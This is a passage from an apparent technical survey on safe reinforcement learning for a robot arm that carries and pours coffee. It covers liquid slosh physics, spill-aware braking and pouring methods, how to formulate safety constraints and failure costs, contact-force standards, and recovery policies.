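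Their controller replans the next two seconds of motion twenty times a second. It slows the container as fast as it can, with a heavy penalty on slosh beyond a set angle. No sensor measures the water's motion, so the controller assumes that the surface is level with the rim when the stop begins and calculates the later swing from the pendulum equations.

In the experiment, a Franka Emika Panda arm carried a cylindrical container 80 mm across, with water 30, 60 or 100 mm deep, along a looping path. The arm made emergency stops at two points along it, with a slosh limit of 5 degrees. A baseline controller braked with the same small penalty on jerk but had no model of the liquid. Hynninen and Kyrki measured the largest slosh angle from video.

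| Water depth | Point 1, liquid model | Point 1, baseline | Point 2, liquid model | Point 2, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 5.9° in 1.02 s | 25.1° in 0.66 s | 6.2° in 0.69 s | 9.6° in 0.69 s |
| 60 mm | 5.0° in 0.99 s | 26.4° in 0.72 s | 5.7° in 0.68 s | 8.9° in 0.70 s |
| 100 mm | 5.3° in 0.98 s | 21.3° in 0.72 s | 5.0° in 0.70 s | 8.3° in 0.69 s |

The container has the same radius as the mug in the worked example, so the slosh angles convert directly to surface heights in that mug. A slosh of 26.4 degrees lifts the surface by 20 mm, twice the mug's gap, and all three baseline stops at point 1 would have spilled. With the liquid model, the surface never rose more than about 4 mm. The baseline caused less sloshing at point 2, probably because the container was moving mostly downwards there and had little horizontal speed to lose.

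Ordinary braking can thus cause the spill that a safety system is supposed to prevent, and a jerk penalty alone doesn't fix this. With hot coffee, the stop could scald the person it was meant to protect. The gentler stop took about 0.3 seconds longer at point 1, and if the speed had fallen evenly, the container would have travelled roughly 7 cm further. That is fine over an empty table but not with a hand 5 cm away. With Pour Coffee's single cost signal, a policy can't learn whether the operator would rather risk a spill or a collision.

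Hynninen and Kyrki also deliberately gave the controller a wrong model, at point 1 with 100 mm of water. When the modelled rod was 50 per cent too long, the controller braked too hard and the slosh reached 7.7 degrees. A rod 50 per cent too short kept the slosh to 3.9 degrees but lengthened the stop by 9 per cent. An engineer who is unsure of the rod length for a mug should therefore underestimate it. The table gives a single value for each condition, so it doesn't show how much the slosh varies between repeated stops.

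Hynninen and Kyrki's controller assumes that the liquid's surface is level when a stop begins. They designed it to work on top of a planner that avoids slosh, but if a learning robot is trying random actions, the surface may not be level. When they started simulated stops with the surface already 5 degrees off level, the slosh exceeded the limit by up to 2.6 degrees for one direction of offset. For another direction, the excess grew in proportion to the offset.

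### Keeping the coffee in on the way

A waiter who speeds up with a tray tilts it into the movement. Cabral Muchacho and colleagues give the condition for doing this perfectly:

$$(a_z+g)\tan\theta=a_x ,$$

where $a_x$ and $a_z$ are the horizontal and vertical accelerations and $\theta$ is the container's tilt. The total force on the liquid then points straight at the bottom of the mug, and the surface stays parallel to the rim. At 2.5 m/s² the example mug has to lean by 14 degrees, and no coffee spills at an acceleration that would bring it to the rim of an upright mug.

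To find such motions, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues plan a path on which the container moves like the weight on an imaginary pendulum, similar to a drinks tray hanging from a handle. A Panda arm followed one of these paths at up to 0.48 m/s and 1.22 m/s² with sideways forces near zero. It then moved a glass of wine at up to 0.63 m/s without spilling, while a simple controller given the same target position spilled it. The researchers don't report the number of attempts.

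This is the most convincing option for a known container on a clear path, because it needs neither training data nor a sensor on the liquid. However, it needs the desired path in advance, and its approximations get worse with large tilts and strong vertical acceleration. The action space also has to allow the necessary tilt. The Pour Coffee policy can tilt the mug around only one axis, so it can compensate for acceleration along only one horizontal direction.

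A fixed tilt limit is a poor rule for preventing spills. *Fetch My Beer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rejects any planned motion that tilts the cup by more than 15 degrees, but only as a quick first check. It then runs the remaining motions through a fluid simulation, because a nearly upright cup can still spill if it moves abruptly, as the example mug does at zero tilt. The tilt check would also reject a mug that correctly leans 17 degrees into an acceleration of 3 m/s², even though its coffee would stay still.

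Li and colleagues use the fluid simulation to filter training examples but consider it too slow for reinforcement learning. They also avoid collecting demonstrations from people steering the arm remotely, because small unintended accelerations make the liquid slosh.

A neural network can learn which motions spill a liquid without an equation for the liquid. In *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics*, Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues (2024) recorded 700 container movements, 655 by people and 45 by a Panda arm. They trained a classifier to label a movement as spill-free or not from its path, the container's shape and the fill level. It correctly labelled 94 per cent of the movements held back from training. Their planner proposes a path around the obstacles and halves the permitted jerk until the classifier labels the movement spill-free.

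The arm completed 29 of 30 real runs without a spill or a collision. The one failure was with a glass 70 per cent full, which had the smallest tilt margin of the six set-ups. When Abderezaei and colleagues replaced the classifier's choice of jerk limit with a random one, only 2 of 10 runs succeeded, so the classifier clearly helps. The classifier let the arm tilt a glass by up to 45 degrees to get around obstacles, far beyond the small angles at which the pendulum planner is accurate.

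A classifier with 94 per cent accuracy can't guarantee spill-free motion, although Abderezaei and colleagues write that the procedure does. The planner also accepts the first motion that passes, so each extra query adds another chance of accepting a motion wrongly classified as spill-free. With containers that were not in the training data, the classifier got 11 of 12 movements right for a beaker and for a graduated cylinder, but only 8 of 12 for a round-bottomed flask. Such errors could be less of a problem in a café with one kind of mug than in a household with twenty.

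Zhu and colleagues use a learned model to predict what the liquid will do under each candidate plan. They tested it on a simulated pickup truck carrying a water tank, rather than a robot arm, where the danger is a rollover. The model estimates the current slosh from the truck's recent motion. In 60 decisions near the safety limit, a planner that treated the water as a rigid block chose an unsafe plan 9 times when a safe one was available. A planner that modeled the water as a pendulum did so 22 times, and the planner with the learned model never did. The pendulum and block results are not directly comparable, because the pendulum planner also used a cruder model of the truck.

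The results were worse for a wider tank that sloshed at a frequency the truck's manoeuvres could excite. There the learned model made 11 avoidable unsafe choices and the rigid-block planner made 27. Without the estimate of the current slosh, the learned model's prediction error near the limit doubled, though the rise in unsafe choices from 11 to 15 could be chance. This is a reason to give an arm's policy a history of the mug's motion, but the truck's figures shouldn't be applied to an arm.

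Reinforcement learning has also produced carrying skills on real robots, mostly by training the hand to stay steady. In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a humanoid robot walked with an almost full cup of water without spilling, even after sudden pushes. *SteadyTray* (2026) trained a separate correction that cancels the shaking from each step, and reports 96.9 per cent success in simulation at varying speeds and 74.5 per cent under external pushes. The same policy ran on a real humanoid whose load included a filled wine glass. The result under pushes matters more for deployment, since people may bump into the robot in a crowded room.

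### Letting the coffee out

When the mug is over the second cup, the robot must control where the liquid goes and how much it pours. In *Explainable Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Robotic Drink Pouring*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) divide a pour into approaching, pouring, slowing down and leaving. They list three typical failures: liquid that misses the cup, a cup that overflows and a cup that isn't full enough. Only the first two make a mess, but a customer would also complain about an underfilled cup.

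The tilt needed to pour increases as a container empties. Abderezaei and colleagues derive the angle at which a still container starts to spill from its shape and fill level, using a flat cross-section. Their formulas put this angle at 14 degrees for the example mug, which is 70 mm tall. The angle rises to 41 degrees when the mug is half full, with 35 mm of coffee, and to 57 degrees when 20 mm is left. A mug held at one angle therefore soon stops pouring. A policy trained only on half-full mugs would tilt a full one quickly towards 41 degrees and pour too much too fast. Pour Coffee's reward uses the same target tilt angle at every fill level.

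The stream also has to land in the cup. Pan and Manocha (2016), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Liquid Pouring Using Supervised Learning*, approximate it as a parabola that starts at the mug's lip. If coffee leaves horizontally at 0.3 m/s, 10 cm above the cup, it lands about 4 cm out. At 0.5 m/s it lands about 7 cm out, which is most of the way across a small cup, so a faster pour needs a different mug position. Their planner uses a neural network to predict the stream from the liquid's surface, then steers the parabola towards the middle of the cup's opening, giving this goal more weight when the flow is stronger. They tested it only in simulation.

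Stopping is harder than it looks. During a steady pour, the camera image and the arm's position barely change while the cup fills, so nearly identical observations can call for opposite actions. Coffee also keeps flowing while the mug tilts back. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVLA*, handle both problems with a running estimate $\hat M$ of the mass already poured, based on images, joint positions and a force sensor in the wrist. A second network predicts the mass $\hat T$ that will still come out during the return. The arm starts to tilt back when

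$$\hat M+\hat T\ \ge\ g_{\text{target}} ,$$

where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the requested mass. With a request for 200 g and 15 g predicted to follow, it turns back at 185 g.

Their robot learned from 758 remote-controlled demonstrations with a coffee pot and water. A scale under the cup measured the true mass for training and scoring, but the robot could not read it during a pour. The average error was 13.1 g, lower than that of the other general-purpose robot policies in the comparison. Although the method was built specifically for this problem, only 53.7 per cent of all attempts both finished the task and came within 10 per cent of the requested mass.

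A robot can't correct an overfilled cup by pouring less next time. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) accounts for this in the reward for a robot that can measure the level only between pours. A plan that overfills the container earns nothing, which encourages caution, and a plan that reaches the target level earns slightly more if it takes fewer pours, which discourages excessive caution.

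Reinforcement learning has a short record on real pouring. The method in *Guided Policy Search with Delayed Sensor Measurements* (2016) cycled through making attempts on the real system, fitting a model to the results and improving the policy. In *Accurate Robotic Pouring for Serving Drinks*, Huang and Sun (2019) describe a 2018 system that learned to pour water in simulation before its developers tried the policy on real robots. According to *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020), that policy poured to the same target heights it had trained on, which is little evidence of how well it would pour to new ones. Pour Coffee later added the constraint on spills.

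The accuracy of learning from people is better documented. Huang and Sun trained a network on human pours and got errors as low as 4 mL with new containers. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* describes an older camera-based controller that missed by 38 mL on average and took 25 seconds per pour, while people in the paper's dataset took 3.2 to 8.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose demonstrations partly because trial and error is hard to justify when each error is expensive. A reinforcement learning method that spills liquid while learning to reach the same accuracy needs another advantage, such as faster pours or recovery from situations that nobody demonstrated.

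### What a learning method has to handle

For the arm with the mug, the physics and the experiments lead to these demands:

1. The policy needs a history of the mug's motion, or a memory that does the same job. For the example mug, one second covers about three swings of the surface. The amount already poured takes a longer memory.
2. Exploration has to be smooth over time. If the arm draws a fresh random velocity ten times a second, a change of just 4 cm/s between commands means an average of 0.4 m/s² over that step, enough to spill if the changes happen to fall in time with the slosh.
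3. The emergency stop has to account for the liquid, including liquid that is already moving. Someone also has to decide beforehand how many extra centimetres of travel are acceptable to avoid a spill.
4. The cost signal should come from liquid in the wrong place, not from tilt or acceleration.
5. Training has to include different fill levels from the start, since every successful pour takes the mug through a range of them.
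6. The policy has to begin stopping before the cup is full, and the reward has to treat an overfilled cup as worse than one that needs a little more.
7. Most practice has to happen without real spills and without full fluid simulation. A pendulum model is fast enough for the carrying part, but it can't represent coffee that leaves the mug, so the pour itself still needs demonstrations or a supply of real liquid and towels.

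## How safety constraints and failure costs are defined

A learning algorithm can't follow an instruction like "don't spill and don't hit anything" until someone turns it into a quantity with a limit. There are several ways to do this, which sound similar but allow different numbers of spills, and most of them treat a splash on the table the same as a blow to someone's hand.

### Four ways to write the limit

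Suppose the arm takes 100 actions per pour, at steps 0 to 99, and the cost $c_t$ is 1 at every step with a spill or a collision.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint. One of the most popular is the CMDP's limit on expected total cost, which for this arm is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{99}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

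This form counts violating steps rather than failed pours, so a ten-step spill counts about ten times as much as a one-step spill. Many clean pours can also offset a few very messy ones.

A limit at every step comes in a mild and a strict version:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le\xi_t\ \text{ for all } t\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{P}[c_t\le\xi_t]=1\ \text{ for all } t .$$

The mild version still averages the cost, but over many pours at the same step. A limit of 0.001 per step allows up to one pour in ten to fail over 100 steps. The strict version allows no exceptions. It suits a continuous cost such as the slosh angle, which must never pass 14 degrees in the example mug. The limit can also change during the task. Wachi and colleagues mention speed limits that vary during a drive, and the arm could have a tilt limit that relaxes once the mug is over the cup.

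A café owner would probably ask for a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during a pour, which engineers call a chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[c_t=1\ \text{for at least one } t\big]\le\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, at most one pour in twenty may fail. A pour that loses a drop counts the same as one that empties the mug over the table, so once the arm starts spilling, the constraint doesn't penalize it for spilling more. Wachi and colleagues describe this form as hard to solve directly, and most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

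The last option is to end the episode at the first violation, as in Pour Coffee. With $\tau$ as the step of that violation and no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of a failed pour,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau}c_t\Big]=\mathbb{P}[\tau\le 99],$$

and an ordinary CMDP algorithm can handle what is really a chance constraint. But the arm never experiences what follows a violation, so it can't learn to rescue a pour that has begun to dribble. At the café nobody ends the episode, and the arm carries on from a situation it never met in training.

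Ending episodes early can also reward crashing. In Pour Coffee, the reward is negative until the mug is near the cup, and a crash ends the episode before more negative reward builds up. An arm that hasn't yet found the positive rewards near the cup may therefore do best by crashing at once, unless the weight on the cost is high enough to outweigh the negative reward it avoids.

### What each limit lets through

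Two hypothetical policies show how much the results of the four forms can differ. The late spiller spills in 10 of 100 pours, each time for one step, at step 80, when the pour begins. The long spiller spills in only 2 of 100 pours, but each spill lasts ten steps, from step 80 to step 89.

| Limit | Late spiller | Long spiller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 0.05, discount factor 0.99 | 0.045, passes | 0.086, fails |
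| Average cost at any step at most 0.01 | 0.10, fails | 0.02, fails |
| Probability of any violation at most 0.05 | 0.10, fails | 0.02, passes |
| Cost at most 0.05 when the first violation ends the episode, no discounting | 0.10, fails | 0.02, passes |

The policy that spills late meets the standard CMDP limit but violates the other three limits. It meets the standard limit because discounting reduces a violation at step 80 to 0.45 of its full weight. Pouring always comes late in the episode, so discounting reduces the weight of the spills that matter most in this task.

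Without discounting, a policy that meets the first limit also meets a chance constraint with the same number, since every failed pour contains at least one violating step:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{any violation}]\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

A test can therefore use the expected count in place of the probability, but this is conservative. For example, the long spiller fails the first test even though 98 of its 100 pours are clean.

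In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone. A 0-or-1 signal for whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse, so they switched to an expected total cost. With $n$ steps per episode, each unsafe step costs $1-\delta/n$, each safe step earns a credit of $\delta/n$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. In the version they used, the credit shrinks as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, so the training signal changes before the robot becomes unsafe.

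Without discounting, their rule guarantees a violation probability of at most $\delta$. They found that discounting worked better in practice, but it weakens the guarantee. By their formula, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a 5 per cent limit guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 8.6 per cent. An engineer can compensate by setting a stricter limit.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a looser one on the average probability of being safe across all steps, and notes that this condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. An arm that is safe at 95 per cent of its steps could still spill for five steps in every 100-step pour.

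An average can also hide large differences between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a small decision problem. At each step, the robot either takes one unit of reward and one unit of damage or ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes exactly 5 every time. If only the expected damage must stay at 5, the best policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy earns the same average reward, but one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in seven ends with more than 10 units.

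These differences disappear at a threshold of zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero, whatever the discount factor. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for this limit when a violation means a wrecked robot or a car accident. It argues that a positive threshold introduces an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk and confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. This is persuasive for collisions with people, but a zero limit is too strict for spills, because someone will eventually bump the table and no policy could meet the limit.

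The choice also depends on what the engineers know in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Puze Liu notes that enforcing a limit at every step of training requires either detailed knowledge of the constraints and the robot's dynamics or a backup policy. Limiting expected cost requires much less, but usually produces a safe policy only by the end of training.

### The case for constraints over penalties

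Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to express safety. They argue against simply subtracting points from the reward for each failure, such as a spill.

In safety engineering, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, which is a separate requirement from doing the task well. If a single reward covers both, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each. No formula converts a limit such as "at most one spill in twenty pours" into the right penalty, so the designer has to find it by training the robot. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

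Their second complaint is that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy doesn't limit what happens during training. They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement brings no useful gain. Unlike a penalty, a threshold expresses that point.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) go further in *Position*, claiming that in deep learning generally, sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. They prove this for a problem with one variable, and the mug example can be adapted to show the same thing. Suppose the arm can move at three speeds.

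| Speed | Reward per pour | Spill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0% |
| Medium | 6.5 | 4% |
| Fast | 10 | 10% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, medium is the best of the three speeds. With a penalty of $w$ points per spill instead of the limit, the fast speed scores highest when $w$ is below 50, and the slow speed scores highest when $w$ is above 50. At $w=50$, fast and slow tie at 5 points and medium scores 4.5, so medium is not the best choice at any weight.

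In this example, however, an arm that tosses a coin before each pour to choose between slow and fast averages 7.5 points with a 5 per cent spill rate, so it meets the limit on average and beats medium. If random mixtures are allowed, an expected-cost constraint therefore won't select medium either, and half the customers get an arm that spills one mug in ten. To get steady behaviour, the designer has to set a limit that applies to every pour.

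The number of training runs needed to find a penalty weight may matter more on a robot. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to run with at least half of its connections removed. Finding a weight that met this requirement took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can meet it in one. On a real arm, the six extra runs would mean more spills. They also argue that a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a weight from 50 to 40 looks like routine tuning, whereas a manager can see and question a rise in the permitted spill rate from 5 to 8 per cent. They still consider penalties appropriate for soft preferences, which probably include smooth motion for its own sake.

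The experiments support the complaint that penalties are hard to tune more than the claim that they can't produce the right behaviour. Mestres and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping below a set height. An ordinary learning algorithm with a penalty did about as well as their constrained method on both safety and performance, provided they chose the penalty weight well. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no way to pick it beforehand. On the drone, larger penalties made training unstable.

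Safety constraints can also reduce reward. Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on 18 simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. A Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, nearly met its safety limits by the end of training but earned only 24 per cent of the reward of plain PPO. Over the whole of training, it still took unsafe steps at about a quarter of plain PPO's rate.

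### Thresholds need choosing as well

Critics of the CMDP point out that someone still has to pick the threshold. According to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this often requires much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. In benchmarks, researchers usually give each task its own threshold, scaled to its difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a single threshold of 20 on six simulated tasks. On the box-pushing and button-pressing tasks, every method's return fell to near zero, so the comparison no longer showed which method was better.

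Benchmark thresholds can sensibly be chosen to separate good methods from bad ones, but a working robot's threshold should depend on how much failure its workplace can tolerate. If the arm can't earn a useful reward while spilling at most one mug in twenty, it isn't ready for that café, and the limit shouldn't be relaxed to one in eight. Automatic threshold tuning, as in Meta SAC-Lag, doesn't determine how many spills the café can tolerate.

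People can still debate a threshold more usefully than a weight. A café owner can say whether one spill in twenty is acceptable, and someone can count spills to check whether the robot meets that limit, but almost nobody could say whether the penalty for a spill should be 40 points or 50.

A harder objection is that a constraint covers only the hazards somebody thought to specify. A cost for spills and collisions doesn't stop the arm from leaving a hot mug at the edge of the table or turning a scalding handle towards a child. Ray and colleagues themselves discuss the criticism that if designers get reward functions wrong, they will get cost functions wrong too, so constraints only move the problem from one function to the other.

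They reply that constraints and learning from people can work together, because techniques that learn rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also expect a learned prohibition to transfer better than a learned goal. A rule against hitting people is useful whether the robot pours coffee or assembles furniture, whereas a reward for pouring coffee is of little use for assembling furniture. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and their experiments don't test it. It also doesn't solve the problem of the mug at the edge of the table until somebody notices it.

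### When the hazard is invisible to the robot

Even a well-known hazard can be hard to define in terms of a robot's sensor readings. For example, a robot arm handling a cup of coffee senses joint angles and forces, but not spills. A tilt limit is a poor proxy for spills, so one solution is to equip only the testbed with an extra sensor, such as a scale under the cup, that supplies the cost signal during training.

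People can also supply the judgement. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, let people teach a robot its safety constraint by pushing the arm. Their robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first step and plans again. Every plan $\xi$ has to satisfy

$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0 .$$

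The features $\phi_i$ describe the motion, and the robot has to learn the weights $\theta_i$. For the pouring task, the features depend only on the state of the arm because the researchers found it too difficult to define a constraint on the water.

The algorithm keeps the set of weights that are still possible and plans with a point near the middle of that set. When a person pushes the arm, it treats the push as pointing towards safer motion and discards every combination of weights under which the push would have made the motion less safe. It uses only the direction of the push, not its force. Each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the remaining volume, which puts an upper bound on the number of corrections. If no combination of weights fits the corrections, the algorithm reports that the chosen features can't express what the person wants.

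In the experiment, a Franka arm carried a watering pot past a small sink and had to pour more than 50 grams of water into it on the way. The robot had no information about the sink's exact size or position. Fifteen students from Arizona State University taught the arm in five trials each, with at most 15 corrections per trial. When a student took hold of the arm, its motors went slack, and the robot recorded which way the student moved the pot.

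The nozzle stayed sealed during teaching so that the arm's mistakes wouldn't get anyone wet. Once a student was satisfied, the researchers switched to an open nozzle and weighed the water. Of the 75 trials, 63 succeeded (84.0 per cent), and these took an average of only 6.88 corrections to teach a constraint that the researchers couldn't write by hand.

However, a pour counted as a success if at least 50 grams of water landed in the sink, so one that put 60 grams in the sink and 60 on the floor would have passed. The researchers don't report how much water missed the sink. The constraint also covers only the arm, so it doesn't change when the pot is fuller or the water is already sloshing. The study shows that people can teach an arm where to tip a pot, but leaves open whether they can teach it not to spill.

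A learned constraint also covers only the places where people corrected the robot. In a companion study, the same students taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate, and all the targets were above the gate. The drone learned where the top edge was and almost nothing about the bottom edge. An arm taught only with the cup on its left may likewise learn little about the constraint on its right.

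A push in the wrong direction can also permanently discard the correct weights, and Xie and colleagues name human error as the main reason for failures in the user studies. They suggest a more tolerant update rule or a filter to remove odd corrections, but have not tested either.

### A spill is not a collision

So far, $c_t$ has been 0 or 1, which is also the default in the benchmark by Ray and colleagues. Their software reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but in their experiments they combine these costs into a single constraint, as Honari and colleagues do with spills and collisions.

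Consider two finished policies that both fail in 5 per cent of pours. One spills in 4 per cent and collides in 1 per cent. The other spills in 1 per cent and collides in 4 per cent. A single 0-or-1 cost gives both of them 0.05. Now let a spill cost 1 and a collision 50:

$$0.04\times1+0.01\times50=0.54,\qquad 0.01\times1+0.04\times50=2.01 .$$

The policy that mostly collides has nearly four times the failure cost of the other. The two policies rank in the same order for any collision weight above 1.

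Other comparisons depend on the weight given to a collision. A third policy never collides but spills in 30 per cent of pours, so its penalty is 0.30 per pour whatever the weight. It scores better than the mostly spilling policy only if a collision counts as more than 26 spills, so an engineer who sets the weight at 50 would choose the third policy, while one who sets it at 10 would choose the mostly spilling one.

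Some weights can come from records of downtime or repair bills instead of guesses. If a spill takes three minutes to clean up and a collision takes two hours of inspection and recalibration, a collision gets 40 times the weight of a spill. The two policies that fail in 5 per cent of pours then lose an average of 1.3 and 4.8 minutes per pour.

Reset time depends on the testbed as well as on the policy. Puze Liu's group trained a robot to play air hockey and used a second robot arm with a vacuum gripper to reset the game. They ran 3,000 training episodes in about 24 hours, or one every 29 seconds. Resetting after a failed shot takes almost no time in such a setup. A laboratory where someone has to refill a mug by hand would measure a much longer reset time for the same policy, so one laboratory shouldn't use another's failure weights to decide what to deploy.

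Severity can also vary within one kind of failure. A cost in grams distinguishes spilling two drops from spilling a whole mug, and a cost in newtons distinguishes a brush against the cup from a hard knock. These costs give the learning algorithm more information than a 0 or a 1, but they require sensors that can measure the spill or force accurately enough.

The alternative to weights is a separate limit for each kind of failure, for example 5 per cent for spills and 0.1 per cent for collisions. Avoiding spills then can't offset a collision, however many are avoided. However, Puze Liu warns that when a learned safety critic estimates expected cost, constraints on different scales don't get equal treatment. His group instead estimates the probability of staying safe, which has no units. This solves the problem of scale, but it again leaves out how bad the failure is.

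### Looking at the worst pours

A policy that loses 2 grams in every pour has the same average loss as one that loses 200 grams in one pour out of 100 and nothing in the other 99. Most owners would prefer the first. Tail-risk measures distinguish the two policies by ignoring the good outcomes.

The *value at risk* at level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of pours do not exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the pours beyond that point, so at the 95 per cent level it is the mean loss in the worst 5 per cent of pours. For the worst 1 per cent, the CVaR is 2 grams for the first policy in the previous paragraph and 200 grams for the second.

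With a spill at 1 and a collision at 50, the mostly spilling and the mostly colliding policy compare as follows:

| Measure | 4% spills, 1% collisions | 1% spills, 4% collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.54 | 2.01 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10.8 | 40.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 50 | 50 |

Value at risk at 95 per cent doesn't reflect any of the failures, because exactly 95 per cent of pours are clean. CVaR over the worst 1 per cent is the same for every policy, because each one collides in at least 1 per cent of pours. So a tail measure is only informative if someone chooses the level with the likely failures in mind. It also still depends on the weight of 50, and it needs more data than an average, since the worst 1 per cent of 100 test pours is one pour.

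Puze Liu describes a method that applies CVaR at every step. It estimates how far the robot will overstep its limits from the current state onwards, and how uncertain that estimate is, then keeps the CVaR below a threshold. This makes the robot more careful when the outcome is uncertain, even if the average is acceptable, which would be sensible with a mug whose fill level the camera can't see.

### Limits on contact force

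Engineers can use an existing scale for contact between robots and people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, sets maximum forces and pressures for contact with different parts of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated its content.

The 2016 specification limits the force on a hand or finger to 140 newtons when the robot presses or traps it, and to twice that for a brief impact from which the hand can move away. The limit for pressing on the face is 65 newtons. Pressure has its own limits, because a narrow edge hurts more than a soft pad at the same force. The figures relate to the onset of pain, so they are well below the level of serious injury.

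This constraint limits contact force at every step, in units that a force sensor can measure. It distinguishes contacts that a 0-or-1 collision signal records as the same. A gripper that touches a sleeve with 5 newtons is within the limit, while one that traps a finger with 200 newtons far exceeds it.

The specification also gives a way to turn the force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring, so the highest permitted speed for a brief impact is

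$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\Big(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ its mass and $m_R$ the effective moving mass of the robot and its load. For a hand, the specification uses 0.6 kg and 75 newtons per millimetre. If the arm with the mug has an effective mass of 4.5 kg, it may move at up to 1.4 m/s near a free hand. The pressure limit can require a much lower speed if the rim of the mug is what hits the hand.

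The force limits in the mug task don't cover scalding. Hot coffee can burn a person even if the robot never touches them, and the emergency stop that keeps the contact force low can spill the coffee. A constraint for this task therefore needs a separate limit for hot liquid near people, based on temperature and distance.

### Why injury should not have a price in spills

If a designer adds up failure costs and assigns 1 to a spill, 50 to a collision with the table and, say, 10,000 to an injury, the total makes one injury equivalent to 10,000 spills or 200 collisions, which the designer may not have intended.

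Suppose a careful policy spills in 10 per cent of pours and never hurts anyone, for a loss of 0.10 per pour. A faster policy spills in 1 per cent of pours and scalds one person in every 200,000. If a burn is weighted as heavily as 10,000 spills, the faster policy's loss is 0.01 plus 10,000/200,000, or 0.06, so it is chosen. Over 200,000 pours, it causes 18,000 fewer spills but burns one customer. If the weight is 100,000 instead, its loss rises to 0.51 and the careful policy is chosen. The choice depends on a weight that nobody can measure and that nobody outside the engineering team is likely to see.

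The sum also doesn't account for who bears the harm. The café benefits from fewer spills, but a customer who never agreed to the tradeoff gets burned. The robot's owner can reasonably trade spills against downtime or a broken gripper, because the owner pays for all of them.

Defenders of such weights reply that every limit above zero accepts some injuries, so refusing to put a price on injuries only hides that price. Governments do put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death when they decide which roads to improve. The argument is fair for public budgets, where the same population pays the taxes and uses the roads, but it is weaker for a café. Unlike a price, a limit also caps the risk to each customer no matter how much coffee the faster policy saves.

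It is better to limit injuries first, and then use severity weights only to compare the policies that meet that limit on losses such as spilled coffee, broken cups and lost time. A limit of one scald in several hundred thousand pours is far too low to check by counting scalds, so in practice the limits have to be set on things the robot can measure in every pour, such as contact force, speed near people and coffee temperature.

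## How methods keep a robot safe while it learns

A limit on contact force protects people only if something enforces it while the policy is still bad. The Lagrangian training that Honari and colleagues used for the coffee task can't do this because it penalizes risk only after violations appear in the data, so the arm has to spill coffee before it can learn not to. Other methods intervene earlier, either by changing a dangerous action before it reaches the motors or by restricting which policies the robot may try.

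Many papers on these methods include tests on a real robot, but often the robot only ran a policy that had finished learning in simulation. Such a test can show that the policy transfers to the robot, but it is poor evidence about safety during learning, because the policy made its early mistakes in simulation.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two policies. The task policy learns to earn reward, and the recovery policy only moves the robot away from danger. Before training starts, the researchers collect examples of violations and train a safety critic on them. At every step, the critic estimates the risk of the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

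For the coffee arm, someone would first have to spill coffee on purpose in enough different ways for the critic to learn the warning signs. The critic can't be relied on to detect dangers that are missing from those examples. The recovery policy also has to take over early, because braking hard once coffee is climbing the side of the mug makes a spill more likely.

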